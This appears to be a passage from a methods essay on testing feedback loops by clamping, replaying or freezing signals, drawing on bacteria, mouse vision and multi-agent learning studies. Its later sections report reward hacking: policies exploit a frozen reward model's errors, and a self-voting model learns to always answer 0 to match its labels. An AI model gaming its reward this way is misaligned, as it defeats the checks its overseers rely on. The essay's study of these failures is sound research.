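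A loop can also be close to sustaining a behaviour on its own without yet doing so. When the 2016 team clamped Per2, Cry1 and Dbp together, the remaining pair, Bmal1 and Rev-erb-α, stopped oscillating, but doubling the strength of one link between them restored a 24-hour rhythm. AI agents that keep learning during a clamp might make a similar adjustment themselves. The behaviour would then continue, but it would be maintained by a loop that had contributed little before the clamp.

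### Stepping the clamp through a range

An experimenter can clamp a signal at many values to predict where a self-reinforcing loop will settle once it is closed again. David Angeli, James Ferrell and Eduardo Sontag introduced this method in *Detection of multistability, bifurcations, and hysteresis* (2004). The experimenter cuts the loop, holds the input at a value w, waits for the output to settle and records it as f(w). The experimenter then repeats this over a range of w and plots output against input. Closing the loop makes the output the new input, so the closed system can rest only where f(w) = w.

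Suppose the measured curve is f(w) = 5w²/(4 + w²):

| Clamped input w | Settled output f(w) | What the output would do to the input if the loop were closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Leave it unchanged |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | Lower it |
| 1 | 1 | Leave it unchanged |
| 2 | 2.5 | Raise it |
| 3 | 3.46 | Raise it |
| 4 | 4 | Leave it unchanged |
| 5 | 4.31 | Lower it |

Setting f(w) = w gives either w = 0 or w² − 5w + 4 = 0, so the rest points are 0, 1 and 4. Their stability depends on the slope of the curve, 40w/(4 + w²)², which is 0 at w = 0, 1.6 at w = 1 and 0.4 at w = 4. Near 1, each trip round the loop multiplies a deviation by about 1.6. An input of 1.1 produces 1.16, which produces 1.26, and the system climbs to 4. From 0.9 it falls to 0. Near 4, each trip shrinks a deviation to about 0.4 of its size. The stable states are therefore 0 and 4, and the unstable point at 1 is the threshold between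 them.

If a group of agents normally sits at 4, a single clamp of the input at 4 produces an output of 4 and doesn't reveal that the group could also rest at 0. A sweep of clamped values reveals both states and shows how far the loop can weaken before the high state disappears. If only a fraction g of the output returns as input, the rest points above 0 must satisfy w² − 5gw + 4 = 0, which has a solution only when g is at least 0.8. Weakening the feedback by more than a fifth therefore sends the system to 0, and it stays there after the feedback returns to full strength. This dependence on history, called hysteresis, is one reason a behaviour may not recover after feedback is cut and then restored.

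In a nonlinear system, clamping a signal at its mean can shift the operating point. On the same curve, if the input alternates between 1 and 4, spending half its time at each and staying long enough for the output to settle, the output averages 2.5. Holding the input at its mean, which is also 2.5, produces an output of 3.05. This shift is much smaller than the one caused by clamping the input at 0, which would bring the output to 0.

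The method works only for certain systems. Angeli and Sontag, in *Multi-Stability in Monotone Input/Output Systems*, require that each constant input leads to a single settled state and that the open-loop system is monotone, meaning roughly that raising the input or the starting state never lowers a later state. Under some further technical conditions, they prove that the closed loop settles at a rest point where the curve's slope is below 1 from almost every starting state. They also give a counterexample showing that the result can fail without monotonicity. A pricing program that follows its rival's price up to a point but undercuts very high prices would not be monotone. Learning changes the curve during the sweep, so the experimenter should freeze the agents first. As a simple check, the experimenter can step the input up and then back down, and the two curves should coincide.

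### Bacteria with and without feedback

*In Vivo Multicellular Feedback Control in Synthetic Microbial Consortia* (Salzano, Shannon and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop built from two strains of bacteria. Controller cells release a signal that makes target cells produce a fluorescent protein. As the targets produce it, they release a second signal, which makes the controllers release less of the first. A chemical called IPTG sets the desired level. The team also built an open-loop version by removing the part of the controllers that senses the targets' signal.

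At an IPTG concentration of 3 micromolar, fluorescence relative to the mean varied six times less between replicates with feedback than without it. The team also varied the starting ratio of targets to controllers from 1:1 to 15:1, a disturbance that the loop should counteract. At 0 and 3 micromolar, targets without feedback became dimmer as their share of the mixture grew, while those with feedback stayed about equally bright. At 5 and 7 micromolar, the effect of the ratio did not differ significantly between the two versions, and the version without feedback varied less between replicates. Salzano and colleagues attribute this to saturation in the targets without feedback.

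The open-loop and closed-loop versions differed in more than feedback. Removing the sensor eliminated the targets' average restraint on the controllers as well as its variation, so it was closer to deleting a gene than to clamping its expression at the mean. The open-loop version could therefore reach a higher output, and the two versions had different operating points at the same IPTG dose. The open-loop controllers also lacked the burden of making the sensing proteins.

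The open-loop and closed-loop mixtures may also have differed in antibiotics. The protocol added only antibiotics that both strains could resist. The targets can survive only one, and the controllers' resistance to it is carried on the same plasmid, a small ring of DNA, as the sensor. If the team left out the whole plasmid, the open-loop mixtures would have grown without that antibiotic. A closer control would keep the plasmid and have it produce the restraining protein at a constant, average rate.

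### Constant messages between agents

AI experimenters often replace a message with a constant. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) trained two agents to occupy two different goals on a six-by-six grid. At every step, each agent sent the other a 0 or a 1, and the agents developed the meaning of these messages during training. After training, the experimenters replaced every message with 0. The success rate fell from 89.4 to 88.6 per cent when the agents could see the whole grid, and from 31.89 to 30.26 per cent when they could see only nearby objects. Hill and colleagues conclude that the agents use the messages to coordinate. But the first difference is only 0.8 percentage points, and would need about 12,000 independent test episodes per condition to reach twice its standard error.

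Sending a constant 0 is also different from sending no message. Before the clamp, one agent moved up 13.54 per cent of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.53 per cent of the time after receiving a 1. A permanent 0 therefore biases that agent towards a particular mix of moves. Clamping the messages at 1 as well would show how much the choice of constant matters, and a one-bit channel has no other constants to test.

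Holding a message at either constant removes the information it carries as well as its contingency on the receiver's actions. A live message can carry the location of a goal, for example, whether or not it depends on anything the receiver has done. Losing this information may make the receiver do worse, even if no feedback ever passed between it and the sender. The message also stops varying, so the receiver may stay in a state that it seldom occupied for long in training. Agents that train with a clamp already in place can adapt to it. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), agents learn their task even when the channel that echoes their own messages is silent.

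### Constant penalties and rewards

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, clamped a signal in the learning loop of a whole team. Their agents earn reward in simulated StarCraft battles and incur a cost when they lose units. A number β, the price of cost, sets how heavily the learning rule weighs cost against reward. Normally β belongs to a feedback loop of its own:

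β ← max(0, β + α(C − d))

Here C is the cost measured in the latest episode, d is the permitted cost and α is the step size. When C exceeds d, β rises, which should make the agents more careful and reduce the cost.

The experimenters compared this live β with constant values. At β = 1, where cost and reward weigh equally, the agents incurred less than half the cost and won more battles than at β = 0. The live β did almost as well as β = 1 under a limit of zero losses. At β = 5, the agents avoided combat and won nothing. On a second task, in which agents jointly move a simulated robot under a speed limit, the live β rose too slowly to meet a tight cost limit. With β held at 1, the agents met the limit and earned the same reward.

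An experimenter who tried only β = 5 might have concluded that the feedback was essential, while trying only β = 1 might have made it seem useless. The good results at β = 1 show that a suitable constant can replace the live signal on these tasks. Testing whether the live signal works better when conditions change would require a disturbance, such as a stronger enemy introduced partway through training.

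Clamping the reward itself removes the learning signal in some training methods. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models, compares a group of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 give advantages of 1, −1, −1 and 1. If every answer receives 0.7, all the advantages are 0. *ExTra* (2026) proves that identical rewards, whatever their value, produce no gradient, so they give training no direction in which to change the model. If training also penalizes moving away from a reference model, only that penalty still has an effect.

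Under GRPO, a constant reward therefore leaves preferences unchanged or lets the penalty pull them back towards the reference model, whereas in Q-learning it erases them. If a behaviour survives a constant reward under GRPO without a penalty, this does not show whether reward maintains it, because the experimenter has in effect frozen the policy. The mistake is easy to miss. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that loss curves and accuracy look stable when rewards within groups are identical.

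The learning signal can vanish even when the reward varies over time. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) analyses rewards shared by a whole group, as when every answer gets credit if at least one is correct. GRPO learns nothing from such a reward because it is the same for every answer in a group. The loop still looks intact, since the reward depends on how well the model performs.

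An experimenter can avoid this by clamping one component of the reward and letting the rest vary. Suppose agents earn a profit with a standard deviation of 1 within each group and an independent diversity bonus with a standard deviation of 2. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which is about 2.2. Clamping the bonus reduces that divisor to 1, so differences in profit count about 2.2 times as much as before. Keeping the old divisor during the clamp prevents this side effect.

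## Replaying recorded signals in place of live ones

A recording keeps the variation that a clamp removes, so comparing it with the live signal comes closer to testing contingency alone. In the best-known experiment of this kind, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) attached two kittens to opposite ends of a bar that turned around a central post. One kitten walked, which turned the bar and carried the other kitten around in a gondola. Both saw much the same surroundings, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney recount in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that only the walking kitten learned to see properly. They modeled a test of learning agents on this design.

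The kitten in the gondola was a yoked control, but besides having no control over the scene, it did not walk while it looked. Walking may itself help a kitten learn to see, for instance by making the visual areas of its brain more active. If so, the passenger would have fallen behind even if control over the scene made no difference. Neuroscientists who show moving scenes to mice have argued over the same problem.

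### Running mice and stationary mice

When a head-fixed mouse runs on a treadmill, experimenters can make the scene in front of it move in step with its running. If the scene suddenly freezes, many neurons in the mouse's visual cortex fire strongly. One interpretation is that these neurons respond to the difference between the movement the mouse sees and the movement its running should produce. Researchers call this a mismatch response. The neurons might instead respond to the freeze alone, so experimenters replayed the same scene, freezes included, to a stationary mouse. The responses were smaller, which seemed to support the mismatch interpretation.

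However, running itself changes how strongly the visual cortex responds, and the replay condition had removed the running as well as the loop. Muzzu and Saleem (2021), in *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, tested how much this mattered. They showed mice striped patterns that drifted at a constant speed whatever the mouse did, and stopped the pattern for a second in a random quarter of the trials. This stimulus was open-loop but was not a recording of an earlier closed-loop session. Of 1,019 neurons, 615 responded reliably to the stop, and the responses were larger when the mouse was running. By the usual criterion, 13 per cent of the neurons would have counted as mismatch neurons, within the range of 5 to 39 per cent reported by earlier studies, although the pattern had never depended on the mouse's running.

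Two further results were evidence against the idea that the neurons compare what the mouse sees with how it runs. A running mouse should expect the scene to flow from front to back, but the neurons responded about equally when the scene stopped, whichever of eight directions it had been moving in. The neurons that became more active at the stop also mostly responded more strongly to still patterns than to moving ones. If running also makes such a neuron more active, it would respond just like a mismatch neuron without comparing anything.

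In a 2023 reply, Vasilevskaya and colleagues objected that Muzzu and Saleem had not measured closed-loop responses, and reanalysed data from mice raised in the dark, whose only visual experience came from virtual reality. *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex* (Muzzu and Saleem, 2023) summarises the results. One group had spent six two-hour sessions in scenes that their running controlled. These mice responded most strongly to a freeze in closed loop, less strongly when they ran during a replay, and least when they sat still during a replay. The other group had only seen scenes unrelated to their running. These mice responded about as strongly in closed loop as when they ran during a replay, but still more strongly in closed loop than when they sat still during a replay.

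The original comparison adds two effects together:

closed loop, running − replay, stationary = (closed loop, running − replay, running) + (replay, running − replay, stationary)

The first bracket is the effect of the coupling between running and scene, and the second is the effect of running. Suppose the three responses in the first group are 10, 7 and 4. The original comparison gives 6, but only 3 of that comes from the coupling. If the second group's responses are 7, 7 and 4, the original comparison gives 3, and none of it comes from the coupling.

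Vasilevskaya and colleagues concluded that a preference for certain visual features might contribute to mismatch responses but could not explain them. Muzzu and Saleem accepted the first group as convincing evidence of mismatch across the population of neurons, and proposed the first bracket as the new definition. They noted that nobody had yet applied it to individual neurons or to mice raised normally. On this evidence, the coupling does affect mice that have lived with it, but the original measure overstated the effect.

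Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller (2026), in *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects*, had volunteers in virtual-reality headsets walk round an oval corridor while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Every 10 to 15 seconds the view froze for half a second, and the visual cortex responded strongly, peaking after 180 milliseconds. When the volunteers later sat on a chair and watched a replay of their own walk, the same freezes produced much smaller responses. This comparison has the same problem as the early mouse experiments, because the body's state changed along with the loop.

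Solyga and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, separate volunteers watched the previous participant's recording before doing their own walk. The closed-loop response was still larger than the replay response, so tiredness or familiarity with the freezes could not explain the difference. The second control used the moment after each freeze, when the view jumped to the walker's true position. This jump produced similar responses in walking and seated volunteers, which is evidence against walking amplifying all responses in the visual cortex. Walking could still amplify the response to a stopped scene in particular, as Muzzu and Saleem had proposed for mice.

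A replay can also cause nausea. The experimenters removed some of the head movements from the recording to reduce it, but some volunteers still gave up. A few agreed to watch the full version. A reviewer of *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses in occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects*, an earlier version of the article, thought the response to this full replay looked about as large as the closed-loop response, but the published article reports that it was significantly smaller. The reviewer also wanted the experimenters to control for the actions people performed, which showing the replay to walking volunteers would have done.

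A software agent's response to a signal can depend on its state. A pricing program that has just cut its price, or is still exploring, may react differently to the same rival price than one that has settled. Comparing a live signal with a replay is therefore fair only if the receiver's memory, recent actions and exploration rate are similar in both cases.

### Two agents that hear their own echo

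*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, by Wu and Xiao, contains an unusually complete yoked experiment, and its results do not depend on the paper's argument about consciousness. Two agents play a game of ten steps. At the start, each agent sees a private number from 0 to 2, which then disappears from view. It also has a context, a number from 0 to 5 that it can always see. At every step, each agent chooses one action for its own private number and one for its partner's. The correct action is

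(private number + the acting agent's context + step number) mod 3

where mod 3 means the remainder after division by 3. An agent can't see its partner's private number, so it needs a message. At each step it can send one of six symbols or stay silent, and speaking carries a small cost. The symbols have no meaning at first. Each pair invents its own code during training, and no two pairs invented the same one. In one set of tests, communication raised the accuracy of the actions for the partner's number from 33 per cent, which is chance, to 91 per cent.

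During the later part of training, the channel replaces a quarter of the messages with random ones. One step after sending a message, the sender receives an echo of what was actually transmitted. If the echo differs from what the agent meant to send, its partner probably received the wrong symbol, and another message may be worth sending. This is a short interaction loop, because the agent's message determines the echo and the echo can change the agent's next message.

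Wu and Xiao trained ten pairs with the live echo, ten with silence on the echo line, and ten with a yoked echo, which was the symbol the same agent transmitted at the same step of a different game. They also trained five pairs without a separate echo line, in which each agent received both transmitted symbols in random order, with no marker showing which was its own.

To test the response, the experimenters ran each game twice with the same random numbers. The agent got its own symbol back in one run and a different symbol in the other. The experimenters compared how likely the agent was to speak at the next step in each run.

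| Feedback during training | Gain in accuracy from communication | Change in speaking after a wrong echo | Change in speaking after the same alteration to the partner's symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live echo | +0.54 | +0.23 | −0.001 |
| Silence | +0.52 | 0.00 | −0.003 |
| Yoked echo | +0.53 | 0.00 | +0.001 |
| Both symbols, unmarked | +0.52 | +0.24 | +0.07 |

All four groups learned to communicate about equally well, but agents responded to a wrong echo only if their feedback during training had included their own current message. Someone measuring only task success would have concluded that the echo had almost no effect.

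The silent condition alone could not have established this, because silence removes every symbol from the line as well as the link between the echo and the agent's message. An agent trained with silence might fail to respond to a wrong echo only because it has never seen a symbol there. Agents trained with the live echo might have learned to speak whenever certain symbols appeared, whether or not these matched what they had sent. The yoked agents had seen symbols on the line throughout training, with the same frequencies at every step, and still did not respond to a mismatch.

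To build the yoked echo, Wu and Xiao separated the messages by agent before shifting them from one game to the next. The two agents swap places at random between games, so copying the symbol from the same position in another game would sometimes have given an agent its partner's symbols, in a different code. The shift was the same at all ten steps, so each agent received a coherent sequence from one other game. Wu and Xiao decided before seeing the result that a yoked response would count as no evidence of the behaviour if it was no more than 20 per cent of the live one and showed no consistent preference for the agent's own symbol over the partner's. The measured response was less than a thousandth of a per cent of the live one.

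A live echo could also remind an agent of its private number, which it sees only once, but a yoked echo can't. Losing this reminder probably made little difference in this game, because a simple classifier could read the number from the agent's internal state with perfect accuracy at every step, whether the agent had trained with the live echo or with silence.

The yoked agents learned to ignore the line because a symbol from another game carried no information about the current private numbers or about whether the last message got through. Responding to it would have added noise to an agent's actions and sometimes led it to incur the speaking penalty needlessly, so training weakened the line's influence. When the experimenters changed the symbol on the yoked line, the agent's internal state moved only 2.8 per cent as far as it did when they changed the partner's message. A replayed correction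 adds variance to a loop with fixed responses, but these agents had learned to ignore the recording. The mice that had only seen scenes unrelated to their running are a possible parallel, since their responses did not depend on the coupling either.

### Cutting the echo during training or afterwards

A cut during training tests whether agents need the live signal to develop a behaviour. A cut after training tests whether agents that already have the behaviour still use the signal. Wu and Xiao made both cuts with silence, and measured how much more often agents spoke after ordinary channel noise had altered their message. With the live echo intact, the difference was 12 percentage points on average. It disappeared in agents trained without an echo, and it also disappeared when trained agents lost the echo partway through a game. (The measure differs from the one in the table, so the 12 points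 and the 0.23 are not comparable.)

In one test after training, the experimenters changed the transmitted message and silenced the echo at the same time. Eight of the ten pairs stopped responding, but agents in the other two still spoke 33 per cent and 11 per cent of the time. Wu and Xiao suggest that these agents could detect the error from their partner's reactions. If so, silencing the echo left a second feedback path open.

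Agents trained with silence instead of an echo seem to have found an indirect way to detect changes to their messages. The experimenters trained a classifier to tell from an agent's internal state whether its previous message had been altered. Always answering "no" would be right 75 per cent of the time. For these agents, the classifier did little better than that up to step 5, but it reached 91 per cent at step 6 and 96 per cent at step 9, about the same as for agents with the live echo. Agents can find a substitute for a signal that is missing throughout training, so a behaviour that survives the signal's removal may still have depended on it in agents that had it.

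Replay after training would be a different test, because agents that had learned with a live echo would suddenly receive echoes from another game. The private number would differ in two thirds of the cases, so the echo would often look wrong even when the message had arrived safely, and the agents would probably speak more. That increase would show that they compare the echo with their own message, but it would be little evidence of how they behave without an echo.

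Wu and Xiao did use replay after training, but on a different channel, the one from sender to receiver. They forced an error at step 2, let the sender respond, and then changed only the copy of the response that reached the receiver. The receiver got the real message, silence, or a symbol the same sender had sent in another game. Its later accuracy on the sender's private number was 7.5 percentage points higher with the real message than with silence, and 7.9 points higher than with the symbol from another game. Both figures subtract the benefit of a message at that step when there had been no error.

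The advantage over the yoked symbol shows that the message's content helped, not just the arrival of a plausible symbol. The extra message added 25 points after an error at step 1, when senders sent messages much more often, but only about 1 point after an error at step 3, when they hardly responded. The partner usually had the private number by step 3, so an experimenter who tested the loop only at that step might have missed it.

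Experimenters also scramble messages by replacing each one with a random symbol. This breaks the link between the messages and the sender's situation, and it can show whether the receiver uses the messages at all. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe and colleagues (2019) trained agents on simple games with a message channel and found a case in which an agent's messages predicted its own next action but had no effect on the other agent. A correlation between messages and behaviour is therefore weak evidence of an interaction loop.

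A scrambled message can mislead a receiver as well as deprive it of information, because a receiver that relies on the code will act on the false message. Wu and Xiao saw something similar when they paired senders and receivers from different training runs. Across 90 combinations, communication brought no benefit on average, and in 51 of them it made performance worse. The symbols were ordinary, but the receivers interpreted them differently than the senders did. When performance falls after scrambling, a comparison condition with no messages can help show whether the cause is lost information or false information.

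### Learning from another agent's experience

In the echo experiment, the yoked agents still chose their own actions and learned from the results, but Ostrovski and colleagues replayed one agent's entire experience to another. They trained pairs of agents on Atari games using a form of Q-learning in which a neural network replaces the table. The active agent played the game, and both agents learned from the same records of its play, in the same order. The passive agent played only when the experimenters measured its skill.

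The passive agent usually did far worse, although the same data had been enough to train an identical network. This held across 57 Atari games and several simpler environments. After 100 million steps, the two agents disagreed about the best action in more than three quarters of the situations the active agent met.

The explanation is that the data do not match the passive agent's own policy. Suppose the active agent overrates a bad move. It makes the move, scores badly and lowers its estimate. The passive agent may overrate a different bad move that the active agent seldom makes. The records then contain few examples that could correct the mistake, so the passive agent repeats that move whenever it plays. A neural network makes this more likely because it estimates the value of rare actions by generalising from common ones.

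Several variations support this explanation. The passive agent came closer to matching the active agent when the active agent explored more, and so tried more actions to which it had assigned low value. Making the game more random did not help, because it added no new choices to the records. Training the passive agent longer on the same data made it worse, so the gap was not simply due to too little training. The gap shrank considerably when a tenth to a fifth of the passive agent's data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did.

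Ostrovski and colleagues also tested a rival explanation for the gap in skill. In Q-learning, an agent uses its own estimates of later situations to update its estimates of earlier ones, so an early error can grow. The researchers had the passive agent learn from the active agent's estimates instead of its own. The passive agent then no longer overrated actions more than the active agent did, but most of the gap remained. The growth of errors therefore worsened the problem but was not its main cause.

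In one variation, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained agent, then froze the original and let it keep playing while the copy continued to learn from the original's games. The copy started with the same skill and the same network as the agent that produced its data, but its performance still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

This makes a collapse under replay hard to interpret. Suppose a pricing agent keeps learning from recordings of an earlier market, and its high prices disappear. The prices might have depended on live feedback from its rival, or the agent might only have lost the chance to correct its own mistakes. An agent that stores its estimates in a table is less exposed to the second problem, because it does not generalise from one action to another. But it still needs examples of every action, and a recording made after prices have settled contains few examples of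 the prices that the agents stopped charging. Giving the agent some experience of its own would help distinguish the two explanations.

The result also depends on which part of the experience the experimenter replays. Each record in the passive agent's data pairs an action with the reward it earned. If an agent instead chooses its own actions but receives rewards recorded in an unrelated episode, it credits those rewards to actions that did not earn them. In Q-learning, its preferences then fade as they do under a constant reward, but with extra noise.

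### Recorded traffic

Developers of self-driving cars often test a simulated driver among recorded cars that repeat the paths they took in real traffic. As long as the simulated driver does what the original driver did, the other cars seem to react to it, because they were reacting to the original. Once it does something else, they can't adapt. If it brakes earlier than the original driver, a recorded car behind may hit it, where a live driver would have slowed down. Replayed conversations fail similarly, because a recorded reply can't respond to a new question.

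In *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*, Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues (2024) examined how replaying recorded cars affects training. They used drone recordings of motorway entries and exits in Germany, cut into ten-second scenes. Using nine training methods, they trained one set of driving policies to control every car in a scene and another to control a single car while the rest followed their recorded paths. They then tested both sets of policies under both conditions.

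When the policies controlled every car, those trained that way had fewer collisions than those trained among recordings with seven of the nine methods. With one of the better methods, 0.39 per cent of cars collided, compared with 0.65 per cent after training among recordings, and cars spent 0.59 per cent of the time off the road instead of 1.59 per cent. But with one method that added a penalty for collisions, the collision rate was the same either way, and cars trained among recordings left the road less often.

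When the policies controlled one car among recordings, Bitzer and colleagues found that the two kinds of training performed about equally. With the same better method, collisions fell to 0.02 and 0.04 per cent. The policy trained on whole scenes still stayed closer to the real driver's path, at an average distance of 0.89 metres compared with 1.03, but the gap was smaller than when the policies controlled every car. A developer who tested only among recordings would have seen little of the difference, because one driver's mistake cannot spread through cars that do not react.

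The comparison changed the amount of training data as well as the other cars' ability to react. A test scene contained about 26 controlled cars on average, whereas training among recordings used only one car per scene, for the same number of passes through the data. The policies trained among recordings therefore had far fewer examples of driving to learn from, which could account for some of their disadvantage. An experimenter could separate the two effects by letting the policy control every car in the scene but using only one car's driving to update it.

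## Freezing the reward model

Freezing the reward model tests whether a behaviour depends on the agents' policy and the reward model adapting to each other as both are trained. Suppose a group of language-model agents writes product reviews, a reward model scores them, and the reviews all become gushing. The reward model may have scored gushing reviews higher from the start. Or, if developers keep retraining it on the agents' latest reviews, each round of gushing may have raised those scores further.

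### One training step with two learners

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, the policy, on mathematics problems and updated its reward model at every step. In the first of each step's two stages, the policy writes 16 answers to each problem. The reward model scores each answer between 0 and 1, given the problem and a reference answer. GRPO compares the 16 scores and makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

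In the second stage the reward model learns. A checking program, which extracts final results and compares them with the reference, picks one correct answer from the 16. Another language model rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong result, and the program confirms that the result is wrong. The update then widens the gap between the reward model's outputs for the two answers by reducing

loss = −log σ(R(correct) − R(wrong))

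where R is the reward model's raw output and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The push on the gap is 1 − σ(gap). It is 0.5 when the reward model cannot tell the answers apart and about 0.02 when the gap is already 4.

Freezing the reward model removes the second stage and leaves the first intact. If the reviews stay gushing after a freeze, the style can persist without a reward model that adapts to it, but the fixed scores may still be sustaining it.

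To test whether reward feedback matters, an experimenter has to break the link between each answer and its score. A constant reward does this but also removes all variation in the scores. Shuffling the 16 scores among the 16 answers keeps their mean and spread, so GRPO computes advantages of the usual size. Each answer is equally likely to receive any of these advantages, which add up to zero, so the updates cancel out on average. A yoked version would use scores from another run. With shuffled or yoked scores, the policy may drift at random, so a fully frozen policy is a useful comparison.

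### A collapse under a frozen scorer

Hong and colleagues trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 10,000 problems. They compared a reward model that kept learning, the same reward model frozen, and the checking program as the only source of reward. The main test was MATH500, 500 mathematics problems on which the model scored 54.6 per cent before this training.

With the frozen reward model, accuracy first reached about 58 per cent. Around step 120 it fell below 52 per cent, while the average training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. The final results put accuracy at 29.7 per cent. With the updated reward model, the training reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05 per cent. A second small model from a different family also ended below its starting point with the frozen scorer and above it with the updated one. (The paper gives the first model's average over five benchmarks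 after frozen-scorer training as 38.9 per cent, but the five scores it lists average 29.2.)

The run with the checking program is evidence that good performance didn't depend on the two learners adapting to each other. Like the frozen reward model, the program never changed, yet the policy trained on its verdicts reached 57.55 per cent, only half a point less than with the updated reward model. A policy can therefore perform well with a fixed scorer if it can't easily fool that scorer.

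The updated reward model also received new information that the frozen one did not. At every step, the checking program identified correct answers among those the policy was currently writing. In a separate test, 345 of the 360 answers the program accepted were correct (96 per cent), although it accepted only 63 per cent of all correct answers. The frozen reward model was not trained further after its initial training on 58,700 labelled answers. The rewriting model was a smaller source of new information, because Hong and colleagues used the model that the policy started from.

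The two runs thus differed in whether the reward model adapted to the policy and in whether it kept receiving verified labels. An experimenter could separate these factors by continuing to train the reward model on the same number of verified pairs, but taking the answers from the untrained policy. If this prevented the collapse, more labelled data would be enough; otherwise, the pairs would need to come from the current policy.

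A standard accuracy test would not have distinguished the two reward models. On a fixed benchmark of answers, the updated model stayed at about 89.7 per cent throughout training, and the frozen one scored 89.4. The difference mattered only on answers the policy had learned to write, so a reward model's accuracy needs checking on those answers.

### How a frozen scorer goes stale

The main side effect of freezing a reward model is distribution shift. As the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on, the reward model's errors tend to grow. The policy learns to exploit these errors because an overrated answer gets as much reward as one that deserves the same score.

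A rough calculation shows how errors can come to account for most of a rise in score. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, with variances of 1 and v. Selecting answers whose scores are higher by 1 raises quality by 1/(1 + v) on average and the error by v/(1 + v). If v is 0.25 on familiar answers and 4 on unfamiliar ones, quality accounts for 80% of the rise in score on the familiar answers but only 20% on the unfamiliar ones. Quality still rises in this calculation, but it can fall if the most overrated answers are also bad.

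Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied whether repeatedly retraining the reward model prevents it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's choices between pairs of answers train the reward model. The study simulated these people with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters. Its choices trained smaller reward models, with 70 or 160 million parameters, which then trained a policy with 410 million.

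In each round, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose between them, and a new small reward model learned from the choices. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps against this reward model, which stayed fixed until the next round. The first round is therefore an ordinary experiment with a frozen reward model, and the later rounds show the effect of refreshing it.

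Over four rounds, the policy's scores from the gold model rose and over-optimisation shrank. Most methods gained little after the third round, and every design still showed a small amount of over-optimisation after the fourth. One likely reason is that the policy keeps changing while each new reward model stays fixed, so the reward model starts to become outdated as soon as training resumes.

The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. By the fourth round this meant 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from having more data rather than fresher data. Wolf and colleagues also tested reward models trained on a sample of constant size drawn from all the rounds, which allows a fairer comparison with the first round.

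Retraining the reward model did not always repair the policy. Restarting from the original policy in each round worked reliably, but policies that carried over earlier training often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. An experimenter who unfreezes a reward model after a collapse should therefore also restore a policy saved before the collapse. Otherwise, the policy may not recover even if the stale reward model caused the collapse.

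### Fixed scorers that did not collapse

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on problems without giving them the correct answers. A teacher model answers each problem eight times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The policy earns 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. The teacher starts as a copy of the policy. Early in training, each step moves the teacher's parameters about 1 per cent of the way towards the policy's, and later steps move them much less. In the frozen version, the teacher never changes.

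In Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, the agents operate a computer desktop or carry out household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld. The reward for each step of an attempt is

R = O + average of S₁, S₂ and S₃

where O is 1 if the whole attempt succeeds and −1 if it fails, and each S is a judgement of that step by the reward model, either 1 or −1. In the updated version, the reward model earns R × S for each judgement, so it learns to agree with the combined reward.

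| Experiment and test | Before training (%) | Fixed scorer (%) | Updated scorer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, MATH500 | 54.6 | 29.7 | 58.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MATH500 | 72.4 | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.8 | 89.5 | 92.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, desktop tasks | 40.4 | 48.3 | 49.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, ALFWorld | 39.0 | 51.1 | 55.6 |

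(The figures from Zhang and colleagues are for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on the MATH problem set.)

The frozen teacher probably avoided a collapse because it answers problems, which don't change as the policy learns. Hong and colleagues' reward model scores the policy's answers, which do change. Since the policy can't give the frozen teacher unfamiliar inputs, the worst it can do is copy the teacher's mistakes. However, freezing limited the quality of the labels, whose accuracy stayed almost flat with the frozen teacher but rose steadily with the updated one.

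Zhang and colleagues also tested a tighter loop, in which the policy's own most common answer was used as the label. The labels improved briefly, and then almost all became wrong. In one example, the model correctly worked out that 109 + 33 = 142 and then gave 0 as its final answer. A policy that always answers 0 earns the full reward because its answers always match the label.

Hong and colleagues' policy collapsed when they opened the loop by freezing the reward model, whereas the policy that votes on its own answers collapsed when its loop was closed most tightly. The results probably differ because a checking program supplied verified labels to Hong and colleagues' reward model when it was updated, while the self-voting policy got no outside correction.

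Wang and colleagues' policy received outside correction whether or not the reward model was frozen, because its reward always included the success or failure of each attempt. A failed attempt can't earn more than 0 and a successful one can't earn less, however badly the reward model misscores the steps. The reward model therefore matters mainly when comparing attempts with the same outcome, so the policy has much less to gain from exploiting the model's errors.

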